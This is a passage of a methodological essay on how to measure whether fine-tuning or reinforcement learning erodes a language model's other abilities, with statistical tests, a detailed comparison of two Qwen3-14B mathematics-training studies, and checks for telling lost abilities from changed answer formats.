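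Neither check rules out earlier exposure. A new dataset may contain old material, and a correct answer may be surprising because the question is hard. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of the tasks' age, since the new tasks differed from the old ones in subject and difficulty. Old tests can still reveal losses. After training on the five tasks with any of three standard RL methods, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 51% to 53% on a set of established image benchmarks, down from 59.5%. Earlier exposure can exaggerate a loss if training erases memorised answers but leaves the underlying ability intact.

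The advice to prefer newer tests is sound, but tasks with low starting scores suit only experiments that first teach the model those tasks. To test whether a model keeps abilities it already has, a researcher needs new questions that the starting model answers correctly fairly often.

### What to compare the trained model with

The basic comparison, between the trained model and its exact starting model, shows that something changed but not which part of the training changed it. To find that out, a researcher needs to train other copies of the starting model differently. Thede and colleagues trained some copies on the same amount of general instruction data instead of the legal mixture. The general data caused more forgetting on some abilities and less on others, so the legal content was probably not the main cause of the losses.

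A comparison of two training methods is fair only if both have improved the target task by about the same amount, since a method that improves it less also tends to affect other capabilities less. Thede and colleagues chose different learning rates for SFT and DPO to give similar results on the target task, but the results matched only roughly. On LegalBench, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 9.6% from SFT and 15.4% from DPO. When a language model compared the medical models' advice with that of their starting models, it preferred the DPO models' answers 69% to 89% of the time and the SFT models' answers only 9% to 42% of the time. The preference data taught this skill directly, so the two methods were very unlikely to match on it. Researchers therefore have to say which measure of the target gain they matched.

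The prompts, length limits and scoring rules should be the same before and after training. Yu and colleagues first limited Qwen3-8B to a few sentences of reasoning and 512 tokens. When they let it reason for up to 16,000 tokens, it solved 70% to 75% of the previously failed problems that had four or more facts. Reasoning training often makes answers longer, so a tight limit can cut off the trained model's answers but not the starting model's. The limit should be high enough for both models, and the researcher should report how many answers each model failed to finish.

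Scoring can matter just as much. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) rescored the same model outputs, changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from the text, and the score on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Researchers should also repeat the training with several random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples. Repeating only the evaluation isn't enough. Thede and colleagues averaged three evaluation runs, but their models always chose the most probable next token, so the runs would have been nearly identical. They don't report repeating the training. Chance in how a model is prepared can reverse a result. Singh compared two methods of compressing models to use less memory. Both methods use a small sample of text for setup, and drawing a different sample changed which method did better in five of eight comparisons.

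Researchers should name the tests and the main measure before they see any results. CapTrack has 52 measures, so someone who chose among them afterwards could support almost any conclusion.

### When no loss is found

Suppose a model answers the same 500 questions before and after training. Forty answers go from right to wrong and 30 go from wrong to right, so the score falls by two points. The standard error of this change is

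√( 40 + 30 − (40 − 30)² / 500 ) / 500 = 0.0167, or 1.67 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −5.3 to +1.3 points. The interval includes zero, so the fall is not statistically significant. But it also includes −5, so the result doesn't rule out a five-point loss, and reporting it as "no loss" would be a mistake.

This calculation relies on both models having answered the same questions. If the researcher had only the two average scores, both around 70%, and treated them as independent, the interval would extend 5.7 points each way instead of 3.3, which is a good reason to keep the individual answers.

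*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest change that a comparison of this kind can reliably detect:

smallest detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d / n)

Here n is the number of questions and d is the share of answers that changed in either direction. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size if it is real. In the example d is 0.14, so the smallest detectable change is 4.7 points. With 200 questions it would be 7.4 points, and detecting a two-point loss would take about 2,750 questions.

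Many tests are far smaller than that. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) notes that the exact version of the significance test needs at least six changed answers, all in the same direction, to reach significance. With 60 tasks, no effect smaller than ten percentage points can be significant. For the 100-question mathematics benchmark in CapTrack, the minimum is six points by the same rule.

Splitting a test into parts makes differences harder to detect because each part has fewer questions. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has about 26 questions per language. If two systems disagree on a quarter of them, the comparison can reliably detect only a gap of at least 34 points at the stricter 1% level. CapTrack has an average of 50 school mathematics questions per language, which may reveal a general multilingual loss but can't reliably show which languages got worse.

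The main way to detect smaller differences is to use more questions. When models sample their answers at random, taking several answers to each question also helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a worked example by Miller in which taking several answers reduced the smallest detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Extra answers can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few questions, and neither method accounts for variation between training runs.

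### Non-inferiority margins

To show that training caused no important loss, a researcher first has to choose the smallest loss that would matter, called the non-inferiority margin. The data support the claim only if the whole confidence interval lies above the negative of the margin. With a margin of five points, the example above does not meet this standard, because its interval reaches −5.3.

The model fails only narrowly, and the result depends on the significance level. A non-inferiority test is one-sided, and many researchers run it at the 5% level, which means comparing the lower end of a 90% interval with the margin. In the example, the lower end is −4.7, so the model would pass. Researchers should therefore fix both the margin and the level in advance.

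*Closing the Social-Semantic Gap* (2026) shows how the two kinds of test differ in practice. The study compared a model's answers to shortened prompts with its answers to the full prompts, using 121 pairs and a 15-point quality scale. An ordinary test found no significant difference (p = 0.21), which alone would have proved little. But a non-inferiority test, with a margin of one point set beforehand, ruled out a loss that large (p = 0.010).

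Such care is uncommon. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none of them stated a margin in advance. Singh also calculates how many questions a test needs:

n = ( (1.645 + 0.842) / m )² × d

where m is the margin and d is again the share of changed answers. With d at 0.14 and a margin of two points, the answer is 2,164 questions. Halving the margin to one point raises it to 8,656. The formula assumes that there is no true loss, and even a small one increases the number needed.

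Singh says these figures give 80% power to show equivalence, meaning that the score has neither fallen nor risen by more than the margin. The power is only about 60%, because a model with no true change can fail an equivalence test in either direction. The formula is correct for non-inferiority, where only a fall matters.

The number of questions needed depends on how many answers change, not on how hard the questions are. A compressed model and its original typically disagree on about 5% of IFEval prompts, so a test with a two-point margin needs 800 prompts. IFEval has 541, so a model that had lost nothing would fail the test about one time in three. Further training often changes more answers than compression does. If 16% changed, as in the Qwen coding model that Harmon and colleagues studied, a model that had lost nothing would fail about two times in three.

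### Testing many benchmarks at once

With enough benchmarks, some will show a loss by chance. If training has no effect and a researcher runs 28 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) made 30 comparisons between models, so it required p to be below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold.

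Holm's correction can overturn an apparent finding. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) made 40 comparisons to check whether compression harmed performance in other languages more than in English. In one, the other languages did worse by 1.1 points, with an interval from −2.1 to −0.1. This result would count as significant on its own, but its p-value after the correction was 0.78.

These corrections guard against false reports of a loss, but they also make real losses harder to detect. In the 500-question example, a Bonferroni correction for 28 tests raises the smallest detectable change from 4.7 to 6.6 points. Finding no significant loss after a strict correction therefore doesn't show that the model lost nothing.

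A claim that the model passed every non-inferiority test needs no correction for multiple testing, because the model must pass all of them for the claim to hold. But an unharmed model will often fail at least one. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. Raising that to 90% would require about a 99% chance on each test, which takes roughly two and a half times as many questions per test. It is usually more practical to name two or three main tests in advance, give each enough questions, and treat losses on the other benchmarks as possible harms to check with new questions.

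## A worked case of training on mathematics alone

Two teams have trained Qwen3-14B-Base on nearly the same mathematics problems and tested it on many of the same benchmarks. Huan and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that reinforcement learning on mathematics also helps with most other tasks, but in October 2026 Cheng and colleagues found losses that the first team had not. Because both teams started from the same model, comparing their experiments shows how much such a conclusion can depend on the training run and the scoring.

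### How the teams trained the model

Huan and colleagues collected 47,000 mathematics problems, the easier ones from one public collection and the harder ones from another. Cheng and colleagues used 48,000 problems from the first team's data. Both teams used GRPO, a common form of RL, with a learning rate of one millionth. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and was scored on whether the final answer was correct. The two runs differed most clearly in length. Huan and colleagues trained for 140 steps, or about one and a half passes through the problems, and Cheng and colleagues for 200, or slightly more than two passes.

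For SFT, both teams used solutions written by Qwen3-32B, a larger model of the same family, and kept only those with the right final answer. They trained for one and a half passes through the data, at fifty times the learning rate of the RL runs. Huan and colleagues trained one version to imitate the larger model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and another to imitate its non-thinking mode. The table uses the thinking version because Cheng and colleagues tested their SFT model with thinking switched on.

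The 2025 columns give the scores from Huan and colleagues, and the 2026 columns give the scores from Cheng and colleagues, all in per cent.

| Test | 2025 start | 2025 SFT | 2025 RL | 2026 start | 2026 SFT | 2026 RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 75.5 | 87.7 | 87.4 |
| AIME24 (competition problems) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 |
| AIME25 (the next year's) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 48.7 | 25.2 |
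| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 | 36.1 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 11.8 | 1.6 | 53.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 |
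| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 63.5 |

### Both teams found wide losses after SFT

In both studies, SFT lowered the scores on LiveCodeBench, CoQA, IFEval and HaluEval. IFEval fell by 27 points in the first study and 44 in the second. Cheng and colleagues also ran tests that the first team had not, and SFT lowered ten of their 14 off-target scores in all. On ToolUse, which requires a precisely worded call to a software tool, the score fell from 30.9% to 4.1%. But SFT raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 13 or 14 points in both studies.

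The size of the gain in mathematics could explain some of the contrast between SFT and RL in the 2026 study, where SFT raised the AIME24 score to 63.0% and RL only to 33.1%. It can't explain the contrast in the 2025 study, where the RL model gained slightly more in mathematics than the SFT model and lost nothing on the shared tests. Huan and colleagues also compared two models trained from the same base on a broader set of problems in mathematics, science, business and other subjects. The SFT model scored 31.7% on IFEval and the RL model 72.0%, so adding other subjects to the data did not protect the SFT model. However, each team tried only one learning rate for each method, so the results are specific to the recipes they used.

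Some of the losses are too large to be losses of knowledge. HaluEval questions require a "Yes" or a "No", so guessing would score about 50%, and a score near zero suggests that the model did not answer in the required form. Huan and colleagues also tested the version of Qwen3-14B that Qwen's developers had tuned themselves. With the same weights, it scored 90.5% on IFEval and 70.7% on HaluEval in non-thinking mode, but 42.9% and 5.5% in thinking mode. Thinking mode alone can therefore produce losses as large as those after SFT. It isn't the only cause, since the SFT model that imitated non-thinking solutions also fell to 41.4% on IFEval and 3.3% on HaluEval.

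The two teams' SFT results conflict on MC-TACO, where the score fell by 29.5 points in one study and rose by 16.7 in the other. Other models' scores suggest a reason. In Huan and colleagues' results, two models score exactly 66.1% on this test and two others exactly 33.9%, which add up to 100%. That would happen if models had to judge each candidate answer, and one pair always answered "no" while the other always answered "yes". The SFT models' scores of 38.2% and 66.7% are close to these values, so SFT may have pushed the model towards one constant verdict in the 2025 study and the opposite one in the 2026 study, with little change in its knowledge about time.

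### Where the two RL runs differ

After RL, nine of the eleven shared scores rose in both studies. The other two rose in the first study and fell in the second. IFEval went from 69.2% to 70.0% in the first and from 66.2% to 59.6% in the second, and HaluEval rose by 5.0 points in the first and fell by 6.7 in the second.

The second team's other losses were on tests that the first team did not run. The ToolUse score fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. Scores also fell on two tests of whether a model correctly refuses harmful requests, from 29.4% to 21.0% on WildJailbreak and from 74.0% to 66.3% on WildGuardTest. The 2025 study found fewer losses partly because it did not include these tests.

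ACPBench shows a different problem. The two studies report very different gains, and nearly all of the difference comes from the starting score they recorded for the same model. In the 2025 study, the score rose by 54.7 points, from 10.7% to 65.4%, which looks like a dramatic transfer from mathematics to planning. In the 2026 study, it rose by 11.8 points, from 54.3% to 66.1%.

The higher figure is probably closer to what the starting model can do. Huan and colleagues used only the multiple-choice questions in ACPBench, so 10.7% is well below the score expected from guessing. They also tested seven further-trained versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, and all seven scored at least 64.3%, whether they were trained with SFT or RL, and on mathematics or a mixture. The simplest explanation is that the starting model often failed to give its answer in a form the scorer could read, and that almost any further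 training fixed this. Harmon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about other base models. If this explanation is right, mathematics training improved planning by 12 points at most, and some of that gain may also come from better-formed answers.

### Training length and scoring as explanations

Neither team has tested why the RL results differ, so the explanations here are inferences from the published scores.

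The smallest change on IFEval that can be distinguished from chance is 4.8 points, assuming about 16% of the answers to its 541 prompts changed. This figure is approximate because both teams scored individual instructions, and a prompt can contain several. A rise of 0.8 points is therefore indistinguishable from no change, while a fall of 6.6 points is probably real. The disagreement is between no measurable effect and a moderate loss.

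The second study's 60 extra training steps gave unrelated behaviour more opportunity to change, but the step count alone cannot explain the results. The model from the shorter run did better at competition mathematics, scoring 55.7% on AIME24 compared with 33.1% for the longer run. Cheng and colleagues fitted a curve to their model's progress, which puts it at about 31% after 140 steps, when the first team stopped, and levels off at about 38%. The second team's model was therefore some 25 points behind at that stage. Either the runs had already diverged for another reason, or the teams' AIME scores are not comparable. Cheng and colleagues published progress curves for five tests, but not for IFEval, so it is unknown whether the IFEval score fell early or only in the last steps.

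The studies certainly scored the starting model differently, because they report different results for the same weights. The gap is 43.6 points on ACPBench, 17.7 on MC-TACO and 15.1 on MATH500. Cheng and colleagues placed every prompt in the model's chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Huan and colleagues do not describe their prompts in that detail. Prompt formatting can strongly affect a base model's scores.

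Scoring is a weaker explanation for the conflicting RL results on HaluEval and IFEval. The starting scores on HaluEval are almost identical, at 35.7% and 35.8%, and those on IFEval are three points apart. Both teams used the same strict accuracy measure on IFEval. This suggests that the two RL runs produced models that behave differently, although a difference in prompts could still affect a trained model more than the starting one. Cheng and colleagues describe a HaluEval question that asks which of two magazines began first. The starting model correctly flagged the false answer and the RL model accepted it. Both replied in the required form, so at least some of the loss on HaluEval is due to judgement rather than format.

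Chance could also make two similar runs turn out differently, and neither team reports repeating its RL run. Huan and colleagues have released their models, so the most direct check would be to score their RL model and that of Cheng and colleagues using the same prompts and scoring rules. If the gap on IFEval remained, it would have to come from the training.

### What the Transferability Index makes of the same scores

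Cheng and colleagues do not report a Transferability Index, the ratio of relative gains outside mathematics to those in mathematics, but their scores are enough to calculate one. Their four mathematics tests are MATH500, the two AIME sets and OMEGA. The RL model's relative gains on these are 15.8%, 131.5%, 80.0% and 55.3%, with a mean of 70.6%. On OMEGA, for example, its score rose from 11.4% to 17.7%. The table gives the six tests that they group as general capabilities.

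| Test | Start | After RL | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 11.8 | 53.6 | +41.8 | +354.2% |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | −6.6 | −10.0% |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 29.1 | −6.7 | −18.7% |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | +13.5 | +27.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 29.4 | 21.0 | −8.4 | −28.6% |
| WildGuardTest | 74.0 | 66.3 | −7.7 | −10.4% |

The mean relative change is +52.3%, so the index is 100 × 52.3/70.6, or about +74. This would usually count as strong positive transfer, although four of the six scores fell. Without CoQA, the mean relative change is −8.1% and the index is about −12, so whether mathematics training appears to help or harm general capabilities depends on this one test.

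CoQA is a poor test to rely on so heavily. Cheng and colleagues scored it by F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. When the reference is a short phrase, a long reply scores badly even if it contains the correct answer. A rise from 11.8% to 53.6% could therefore come largely from shorter answers.

The index also ranks the two studies in a surprising order. On the four general tests that both teams ran, it is +29 for Huan and colleagues' RL model, which improved on all four, and about +125 for Cheng and colleagues' model, which got worse on two. The second figure is higher partly because Cheng and colleagues' model improved more on CoQA and partly because it gained less in mathematics, which makes the divisor smaller. Without CoQA, the figures fall to about +5 and −1, a fairer summary of the small and mixed effects on the remaining tests.

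ACPBench has the same influence on the 2025 study's index for other kinds of reasoning. Huan and colleagues report an index of +79.6 for RL and +68.6 for SFT on thinking-mode solutions. Recalculating from their individual scores gives about +84 for RL and +86 for SFT, which puts SFT slightly ahead. The published 68.6 is also the SFT model's ACPBench score, so it may be a copying error. Without ACPBench, the index is about +15 for RL and roughly zero for SFT. RL therefore does appear to transfer better to science, programming and medicine, but the transfer is far smaller than the published +79.6 suggests.

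Two of the printed averages are wrong as well. The RL model's scores on the four other reasoning tests are 57.7, 40.6, 65.4 and 40.2, which average 51.0, not 60.0. The average for SFT on non-thinking solutions should be 44.1, not 45.2. The error in the RL average matters more, because it inflates RL's lead over thinking-mode SFT from 5.7 points to 14.7. The individual scores and the printed differences between them agree with the lower figure.

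### The same problems with another model, and with code added

Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an already instruction-tuned model from Google, on the same mathematics problems. SFT lowered all 14 of its off-target scores and did little to improve its mathematics. IFEval fell from 69.3% to 23.9%, while MATH500 went from 80.9% to 80.3%. A larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, so Cheng and colleagues suggest that its style of reasoning suits another Qwen model better than it suits Gemma.

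After RL, Gemma's and Qwen's scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 off-target tests. The table shows the six on which both models' scores changed by more than two points.

| Test | Change in Qwen | Change in Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | +2.6 | −3.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| ACPBench | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| ToolUse | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| Science (science questions) | +4.2 | −4.2 |
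| MC-TACO | +13.5 | −8.4 |

Some of these contrasts are uncertain. The ToolUse scores are all whole multiples of 1/97, so the test evidently has 97 questions, and the changes amount to eight questions for Qwen and nine for Gemma. Gemma also learned little from RL, gaining two points on MATH500 and 2.5 on AIME24, so its results offer little information about what happens when a large gain in mathematics transfers. They do show that side effects found in one model can't be assumed to occur in another, even with identical training problems.

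The models' different starting points may explain part of the pattern. Qwen3-14B-Base could still gain on several tests by learning to answer properly. Gemma had already learned this, so mathematics training had little left to fix and could still lower its scores. On ACPBench, Gemma started at 69.3%, above Qwen's final score.

Scores on the tests of instruction following, invented facts and refusal fell in both models. Gemma's losses on these tests were only 1.0 to 1.7 points, each too small to count as evidence on its own.

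Cheng and colleagues also trained a second copy of Qwen on the mathematics problems plus 5,000 programming problems, scoring each program by the share of ten tests it passed. Unsurprisingly, this model did better on CodeContests than the one trained on mathematics alone, scoring 30.2% against 23.6%. It also did better on 11 of the 14 off-target tests. But it still scored below the starting model on ToolUse, IFEval, HaluEval and both refusal tests, and its IFEval score of 56.7% was lower than after training on mathematics alone.

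More surprisingly, the copy trained with code was much better at mathematics, although programming made up less than a tenth of its training problems. It scored 46.2% on AIME24, while the copy trained on mathematics alone scored 33.1%. Programming practice may help with competition mathematics, or two such runs may differ by this much through chance. If the difference is due to chance, chance would also explain much of the disagreement between the 2025 and 2026 studies. Repeating the mathematics-only run with different random seeds would distinguish these possibilities.

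### Other studies of training on mathematics

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of experiments, reported in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, and found less transfer than either of the other teams. They used GRPO to train base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, repeating each configuration three times. Scores improved on mathematics tests outside the training data, from school problems to competitions, but hardly changed on programming (HumanEval) and science (SuperGPQA). The larger models got worse during training at Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. The decline was clearest in the models with 14 billion parameters.

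Tan and colleagues suggest that intensive training on mathematics may damage other kinds of reasoning. Because they repeated the runs, random variation in training is a less likely explanation than it is for the two Qwen3 studies. But the test has only 200 puzzles, so if a fifth of the answers changed, a single comparison could reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more. The prompt also asks for the solution as a structured table inside special tags, a format that mathematics training never rewards. Answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, which would lower the score of a model that had learned to reason at greater length. The result is a good reason to include logic puzzles among the off-target tests, but it doesn't establish that the models lost the ability to solve them.

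The form of the training solutions can determine whether transfer is positive or negative. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, first studied SFT on short solutions. They trained Mistral-7B on ordinary conversations, either alone or mixed with mathematics, which tests directly for negative transfer. Adding worked solutions in words raised GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 40.7% to 72.4%, but lowered six of eight general reasoning scores. Adding solutions written partly as code also lowered six. The paper's text puts these counts at seven and eight, which does not match its reported scores. Most of the losses were under three points, so their consistency is stronger evidence than any single result.

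Training on long solutions had the opposite effect. LIMO is a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that its developers fine-tuned on only 817 mathematics problems, with long solutions that include checks of their reasoning. It beat its starting model on all six general reasoning tests that Zhou and colleagues ran. Its score on Zebra puzzles rose from 26.4% to 44.5%, and its answers to them grew from about 680 to 2,700 tokens. A related model, s1.1, also learned from long solutions to 1,000 mostly mathematical problems. When Zhou and colleagues had another model shorten those solutions and trained on the shortened versions, scores fell below the starting model's on all the general tests except GPQA-Diamond. The questions were the same, so the content of the mathematics cannot explain the difference. A habit of working at length seems to have carried over to other subjects.

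Zhou and colleagues did not test LIMO on instruction following. Huan and colleagues did, and found that its scores fell on all four of their tests that need little reasoning. The score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell from 79.1% to 75.9%, and the score on HaluEval fell from 77.5% to 71.2%. LIMO therefore improved broadly in reasoning but got modestly worse elsewhere.

LIMO is also a cleaner check on scoring than the Qwen3 runs, because both teams tested the same two released models and neither team trained them. On GPQA-Diamond, Zhou and colleagues found a rise from 50.0% to 55.1%, while Huan and colleagues found a rise from 40.4% to 62.3%. Only differences in testing can explain why the gain was 5 points in one study and 22 in the other. Zhou and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens, and LIMO's answers averaged about 4,000 tokens on this test, so the limit may have cut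 off some of the longest ones.

Even the gain on the target task may not be specific to mathematics. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports RL experiments on the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base with data from several domains, including mathematics, science and puzzles. The MATH500 score rose by about 20 points whichever domain the training used, with puzzles helping least and mathematics most. The paper suggests that pretraining had already included a great deal of mathematics, so training in any domain could bring out the model's mathematical ability. Logic and puzzle scores, however, barely responded to training in other domains. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on science questions might therefore also have produced some of its 12- or 27-point rise on MATH500. Measuring how much would require a copy of the model trained by RL without any mathematics, which neither team made.

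## Telling a lost ability from a changed habit

A lower score doesn't always mean a model has lost an ability. The model may still have it but answer in the wrong form, reach the length limit before finishing, or mistake the question for a different kind of task. A higher score may mean only that training taught the model to show an ability it already had. Four checks help tell these cases apart. In order of increasing effort, they are reading the failed answers, changing the prompt, sampling many answers to each question, and retraining the model lightly.

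### Reading failed answers and changing the prompt

Reading a few dozen failed answers takes little time and often reveals the problem. Cheng and colleagues did this for Qwen3-14B-Base, which did worse on ToolUse after reinforcement learning on mathematics. One prompt asked for five facts about axolotls, with sources. The starting model wrote a single correct call to a tool named getAxolotlFacts. The trained model wrote the same call, but then requested the tool's output, made up further exchanges and repeated the call, so the scorer marked it wrong. It still chose the right tool but no longer stopped after calling it. One example can't explain the whole fall in the score, but rescoring every answer on its first call alone would show how much of the fall comes from this habit.

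Readers should also check whether answers were cut off by the token limit. Cheng and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens on several tests but only 4,096 on ToolUse, Science and the refusal tests. A model trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens could easily reach the lower limit before finishing its answer.

Another check, which takes slightly more work, is to change the prompt. Harmon and colleagues found that a model with extra pretraining on code might answer a question about a US president and then add code, often containing more answers, which made the intended answer hard to extract. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) offer a general explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. As Harmon and colleagues summarise it, fine-tuning skews the model's inference about which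 task it faces but does not erase the ability. A model fine-tuned on mathematics might treat a simple reading question as a problem to work through at length. A prompt that makes the task clearer should then restore its performance.

If the trained model is given help, such as worked examples in the prompt, the starting model needs the same help for a fair comparison. If the examples raise both models' scores by ten points, the gap between them is unchanged and still unexplained. If several prompts fail to restore an ability, a better prompt might still restore it.

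### Sampling many times and retraining lightly

Repeated sampling shows whether a model can still occasionally find the right answer. Suppose its chance of solving a problem falls from 60% to 5%. In 64 attempts it still has a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once, so the ability has become unreliable but has not disappeared.

Researchers usually take more samples than they need and estimate Pass@N from all of them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard formula for one problem, with n samples of which c are correct:

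Pass@N = 1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that N answers picked at random from the n samples are all wrong. With two correct answers among 256 samples, Pass@16 is about 12%. The paper recommends reporting Pass@N for a range of N, because accuracy in one attempt and coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts, can move in opposite directions.

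A high Pass@N is poor evidence of knowledge when answers are easy to guess, as on a multiple-choice test. A model that picks at random among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts.

Light retraining tests whether a small amount of further training restores the score. The retraining examples must not contain the tested answers or let the model infer them. Giving the same retraining to a model that never had the ability also helps. If that model reaches the same score just as fast, a quick recovery is not evidence that the ability survived.

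### Two suspicious scores

Cheng and colleagues' Qwen and Gemma models both scored 0.0% on HaluEval and Science after SFT on mathematics. Guessing would score about 50% on HaluEval, so the form or length of the answers probably caused the zeros there.

A researcher could first read the answers to see whether they contain a verdict that the scorer missed, break off early or never reach a verdict. Truncation is more plausible on Science, where the limit was 4,096 tokens, than on HaluEval, where it was 32,768. The researcher could then switch off thinking mode or ask for a one-word answer. If Gemma, which started at 61.2% on HaluEval, scored about 60% again, it would still have the ability to judge the answers. Clear verdicts that were right only half the time would suggest that it had lost that ability. Sampling would show whether the models ever answer in the required form, but not whether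 they can still tell which answer is right. If no prompt worked, the researcher could retrain the models on a few dozen short yes-or-no answers about an unrelated subject.

Cheng and colleagues scored two other tests, HeadQA and MC-TACO, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so the model did not have to write anything. After SFT, both models still scored far above zero, and Gemma's scores fell by only 4.9 and 9.1 points. This fits the view that SFT mainly damaged how the models answer, although these tests cover different subjects. Cheng and colleagues don't report running the checks above, so the cause of the zeros remains open.

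The other suspicious score is Qwen3-14B-Base's rise from 11.8% to 53.6% on CoQA after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Shorter answers could explain much of it, because extra words lower the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference answer)

Suppose the reference answer has three words and the model's reply contains all of them. A 48-word reply scores 6/51, or 11.8%, and an eight-word reply scores 6/11, or 54.5%. So the starting model, which scored 11.8%, could have been right every time or wrong most of the time.

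Harmon and colleagues had to stop base models from continuing into further questions, so long replies are a likely cause here too. To check, a researcher could cut every reply after its first sentence and rescore both models, then show the starting model a few examples of short answers. If the starting model's score rose to about 50%, the mathematics training had mostly taught the model to stop. If it stayed near 12%, the trained model probably became better at finding answers in a passage. Cheng and colleagues' results don't show which explanation is right either.

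### Experiments that recover lost abilities

The clearest evidence for hidden abilities comes from experiments with invented facts, where researchers know exactly what a model has learned. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on descriptions of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about their birthdays, universities and employers. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

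Zheng and colleagues next retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The retraining could not have supplied the missing answers, because one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. Yet accuracy returned to nearly 100% in a copy taken after 150 steps, and to 96% in a copy taken at the end of training. The model had kept almost all the facts but had stopped using them to answer the questions. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting.

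Their safety experiment is less conclusive. Ten training examples that gave Llama-2-7B-Chat a new, obedient identity cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals then raised it to about 99%. The score measures only how often the model resists harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would also score well. Testing the model on harmless requests too would show whether it could still tell them from harmful ones.

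Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that hidden facts can return without any reminder. They trained a model on two groups of invented people, with each group's answers drawn from its own list, and then on new people whose answers all came from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered while the model was still learning about the new people, and then slowly declined. Early in training, the model's representations of the old facts had all shifted in the same direction, towards the new answers. When Palit and colleagues subtracted this shift, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The shift had therefore hidden many facts early in training, and the slow decline came from the erosion of individual facts.

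Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, on new facts. Its recall of old facts fell and then recovered when the new facts were about invented people, but never recovered when they were about real products. But they could restore most of the lost facts by removing one direction from the change in each weight matrix, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. So a score can stay low throughout training even though much of the knowledge is still there. This is evidence about factual recall in small models, and reasoning skills may behave differently.

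Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes a more practical case. The AI company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B on them, alone or mixed with general chat data. This weakened the model's instruction following, and the company used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher to restore it. The trained model wrote answers to general prompts, the teacher computed each token's probability, and further training moved the trained model's probabilities towards the teacher's.

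| Model | Questions about company documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70% model after the repair | 41% | 83% |

The recovery on IFEval is weak evidence that the ability was hidden. The teacher demonstrated the lost behaviour token by token, so the model may have relearned it. The four-point gain is also close to the smallest change a test of this size can detect. The reported repair starts from the 70% model, which had lost only six points, not from the one that had lost 40.

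The rise from 36% to 41% on questions about company documents is more informative. The repair used no company documents, and the teacher scored only 18% on these questions, so neither could have supplied the extra knowledge. Unless the rise is noise, the model had learned facts in the earlier training that it could not use until the repair.

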